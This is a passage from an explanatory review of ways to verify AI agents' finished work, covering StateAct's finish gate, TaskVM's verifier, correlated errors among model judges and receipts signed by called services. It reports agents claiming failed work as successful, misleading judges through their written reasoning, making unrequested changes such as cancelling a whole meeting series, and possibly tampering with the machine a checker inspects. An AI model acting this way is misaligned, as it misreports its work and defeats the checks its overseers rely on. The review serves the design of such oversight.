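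The restriction on editing has a gap because the gate also has a shell, which can change files, and the paper describes no read-only mode for the shell. An operator could close the gap by running the gate under an account without write permission.

### How often the gate was right

Yang, Jian and colleagues tested StateAct on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. The agent declared 105 of the tasks finished. The table compares the gate's final verdicts on those 105 with the benchmark's own scores.

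| Final verdict | Fully correct | Not fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |

The gate was right in eight of its nine final rejections, but its acceptance of a result was very weak evidence that the result was fully correct. Of the 96 results it accepted, 29% were fully correct, compared with 28% of all 105. The scoring is strict, since one wrong detail stops a result from counting as fully correct, and the average task earned 61.6% of the available credit. Even so, an operator who released every accepted result would have released 68 with at least one error.

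The researchers attribute only 14 of the 68 wrong acceptances to faults that a check of the result's structure could have caught, such as a file saved in the wrong place. Most of the others involved wrong values or misread instructions. To check a value, the gate has to derive it again from the same sources, and it tends to interpret those sources the same way the agent did.

Suppose the customer had used a coupon and paid $34 for a kettle listed at $38. The agent takes the price from the product page and refunds $38. The gate reads the same page, finds a posted refund of $38 in the payment ledger and accepts the refund. The gate would have caught the mistake if the shop had written a condition that the refund must equal the amount charged.

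The gate can sometimes lead the agent to correct a value. In the task with 40 sales leads, the gate worked out each lead's status again and found that the agent had used an outdated record for one lead. The agent then found a newer email, corrected the status and passed the second check.

### The gate's effect on success and cost

The gate sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of them ended up fully correct. Some of those six might have been correct without the gate, so the researchers also ran StateAct with the gate turned off. The first row of the table shows the benchmark's reference agent, which uses the same model but works from screenshots.

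| System | Fully correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct without the gate | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |

The gate's 3.8-point difference amounts to four tasks out of 108, which could be due to chance. The paper gives no margin of error for it.

The gate also can't be credited with a fixed share of StateAct's 6.3-point lead over the reference agent. Turning off the features that manage the agent's plan and memory lowered the score by 5.6 points, and making the main agent work through the screen lowered it by 8.4. Together with the 3.8 points lost without the gate, these losses total 17.8 points, nearly three times the lead, so the parts evidently depend on one another.

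StateAct cost about $7.80 per task, compared with about $72 for the reference agent. The researchers do not give a separate cost for the gate. The gate probably raised StateAct's cost, because every check uses model calls and every rejection creates more work for the agent.

### Checking that nothing else changed

StateAct's gate starts after the agent finishes and receives no record of what the machine contained before the agent started. It can check for the requested result but may be unable to detect a change that nobody requested.

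*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TaskVM, a system for agents that work through an application's screen. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. When the agent reports that it is done, a separate verifier examines fresh screenshots. It must find visible evidence that the agent made the change, and the protected items must still have their old values. Requiring evidence of a change stops an agent from claiming credit for a value that was already right.

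The paper's example is a project briefing that the user wants to postpone by a day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team have to change, but a flight booking has to stay as it is. If the agent also moves the flight, a check of the first condition alone would still pass the work because the briefing is on its new date, and the user would discover the changed flight later. The verifier also checks the second condition, so it rejects the work.

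In the tests of office work in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal also made a change the user had not authorised. Many of these runs were on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and any change counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%. In one case the user wanted to cancel a single occurrence of a recurring meeting. The agent cancelled that occurrence and then the whole series, which would pass a test that checked only whether the occurrence was cancelled.

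Unrequested changes were rarer in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026). Its benchmark checks only that the requested state exists, so an agent that also creates a second record still gets full credit. The researchers reviewed the agents' requests separately. On tasks that asked only for information, an agent working from a command line changed something in 9 of 465 cases, and one with ready-made tools did so in 2 of 466. These tasks gave the agents little reason to change anything, so the rates probably understate the risk in tasks that require changes.

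A list of protected items covers only what somebody thought to protect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) says that nobody can list every way a task might go wrong, and recommends a separate review of the agent's actions to look for unrequested effects. An operator can also list the permitted changes and treat any other change as a violation, as EffectMatch and *Task Success Is Not Enough* do. In the kettle example, the list would contain one refund and one message. If the agent also cancelled the customer's other order, the check would flag the cancellation even though nobody had thought to protect that order. The check requires a complete record of the changes, which screenshots cannot provide.

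TaskVM met every applicable condition in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that used the same model and worked directly from screenshots. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long. The three-task difference could be due to chance, and TaskVM's other features may have contributed, so the result is weak evidence about the verifier itself.

The two designs also use different evidence. TaskVM's verifier checks what appears on the screen, so it works with any application that has one. But a spreadsheet cell looks the same whether it contains a formula or a typed number, and some rows may be hidden, so a protected item could change without any visible sign. StateAct's gate can read the stored formula and the hidden rows, but only if the application stores its data in a form that code can read.

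### What makes a checker independent

The share of tasks in which a mistake gets past both the agent and the checker is

share the agent gets wrong × share of those mistakes the checker accepts

Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 10% of tasks, and the checker misjudges 10% of tasks. If their errors are unrelated, about one task in 100 ends with an undetected mistake, but if they go wrong on the same tasks, ten do. The checker's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so an operator has to measure how it performs on the agent's mistakes.

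One way to reduce shared errors is to keep the agent's account away from the checker. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written reasoning could mislead model judges into approving failed work, even when they also had its actions and screenshots. Warning the judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. StateAct avoids this weakness by withholding the agent's account from the checker.

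A checker can still be too lenient when it doesn't see the agent's text. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, gave models the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 agent runs, without the agents' text, and asked whether each task had succeeded. The models recognised only 34% to 78% of the failures, depending on the model and its settings. They also approved flawed work by agents built on other companies' models, and a majority vote over several answers did not help.

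This result complicates the explanation for the StateAct gate's 68 wrong acceptances. Yang, Jian and colleagues rule out the bias that Andrade and colleagues found because the gate never reads the agent's narration. But the judges in the earlier study had no narration either, although they did see the agent's actions, which the gate does not. The gate may share the agent's reading of the sources, or it may be too willing to approve. The published figures fit both explanations.

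Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting the judgment into two steps. The model first uses the task and the opening screenshot to describe what success would require, then examines the run. This raised the share of failures it recognised by up to 25 percentage points, but some models also rejected slightly more of the successful runs. A finish gate could also write down its requirements before it opens any files, though nobody appears to have tested this with StateAct.

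A checker needs separate evidence as much as it needs separate context. In the robot tasks, Codex reported some failures as successes, usually without looking again, and a fresh copy of the same model, GPT-6 Astra, recognised most of them as failures. StateAct's gate rejected only 8 of the 76 faulty results that reached it, and most of those faults were in work that required correct reasoning about documents. A second copy of the model therefore seems to help most when the agent didn't look at the evidence, and least when it looked but misunderstood what it saw.

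The checker also needs its own permissions, like the read-only verifier in a completion contract. StateAct's gate instead inspects the machine the agent has just used. If the agent has replaced a program on that machine, the replacement could give the gate false readings. GitLab's Sandbox Probe has the same weakness. A check from another machine, with separate credentials, would avoid this weakness.

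### Whether a different model helps

A checker bought from another company may share fewer of the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, make more of the same mistakes. But it also found more shared errors among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

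Newer evidence gives less support for using a judge from a different company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge which of two answers is better, the errors of judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar overlap between language models and a different kind of model built for making decisions, with the language models repeating nearly all of the other model's confident errors. Some of that overlap may come from unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human graders, which would mislead any judge.

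None of these four studies tested a checker with access to the system an agent had changed, so they don't show how much a different model would improve StateAct's gate. TaskVM doesn't show this either, because all its roles used GPT-5.6 Sol, and its developers acknowledge that the agent and the verifier could fail together. An operator can easily test this by giving two candidate checkers the same past failures by the agent and counting how many each one accepts. Ordinary code that reads the ledger is better than either checker when someone can state the condition exactly.

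### Receipts signed by the service

A checker may also need to know which calls the agent made, but a log written by the agent's own platform could be wrong or altered. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a call should sign a receipt for it.

1. The agent gets an access token that contains the shop's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
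2. The agent sends the token to the payment service with its refund request.
3. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result ("success", "error" or "denied") and hashes of the request and the response.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and submits it to a public log in which any later change to an entry would be detectable.
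5. The shop uses a hash of the token to find the receipt, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

The agent never holds the service's signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a refund it did not request. The receipt contains only hashes, so the shop needs its own copies of the request and response to check against them. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about half a millisecond, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

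Other designs put the signature closer to the agent. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the platform that runs the model's tool calls signs the receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses a proxy outside the agent's process. Figuera also describes two draft standards submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols. In both, a proxy or gateway that the operator controls does the signing.

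| Who signs | What the receipt protects against | Whom the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent platform | A model that invents a tool call | The platform and its operator |
| A proxy outside the agent's process | A compromised agent process as well | The proxy's operator |
| The called service | A dishonest operator as well | The service |

The shop runs its own agent, so a proxy's signature may be enough. A customer who hires another company's agent has more reason to want the service's signature. In his comparison, Figuera lists only his own design as one in which the called service signs. But he also describes a version of Signet, an open-source project, in which the tool server signs its responses with its own key.

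Receipts signed by services could help find unwanted changes. For example, a second refund would produce a second receipt whether or not the agent mentioned it. But a missing receipt proves little, because the service may not issue receipts, the log may fail to return them, or the agent may have acted without calling any service. Figuera acknowledges that a dishonest service could also sign a false receipt, and that no service had adopted the design when he wrote in May 2026.

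Even a genuine receipt covers only the tool call itself. *Epistemic Guard* records separately whether a tool ran and whether the call succeeded, which exposes an agent that treats an error as a success. But if the payment service accepted a refund and later rejected it, both fields would remain positive, so the shop would still have to check the ledger.
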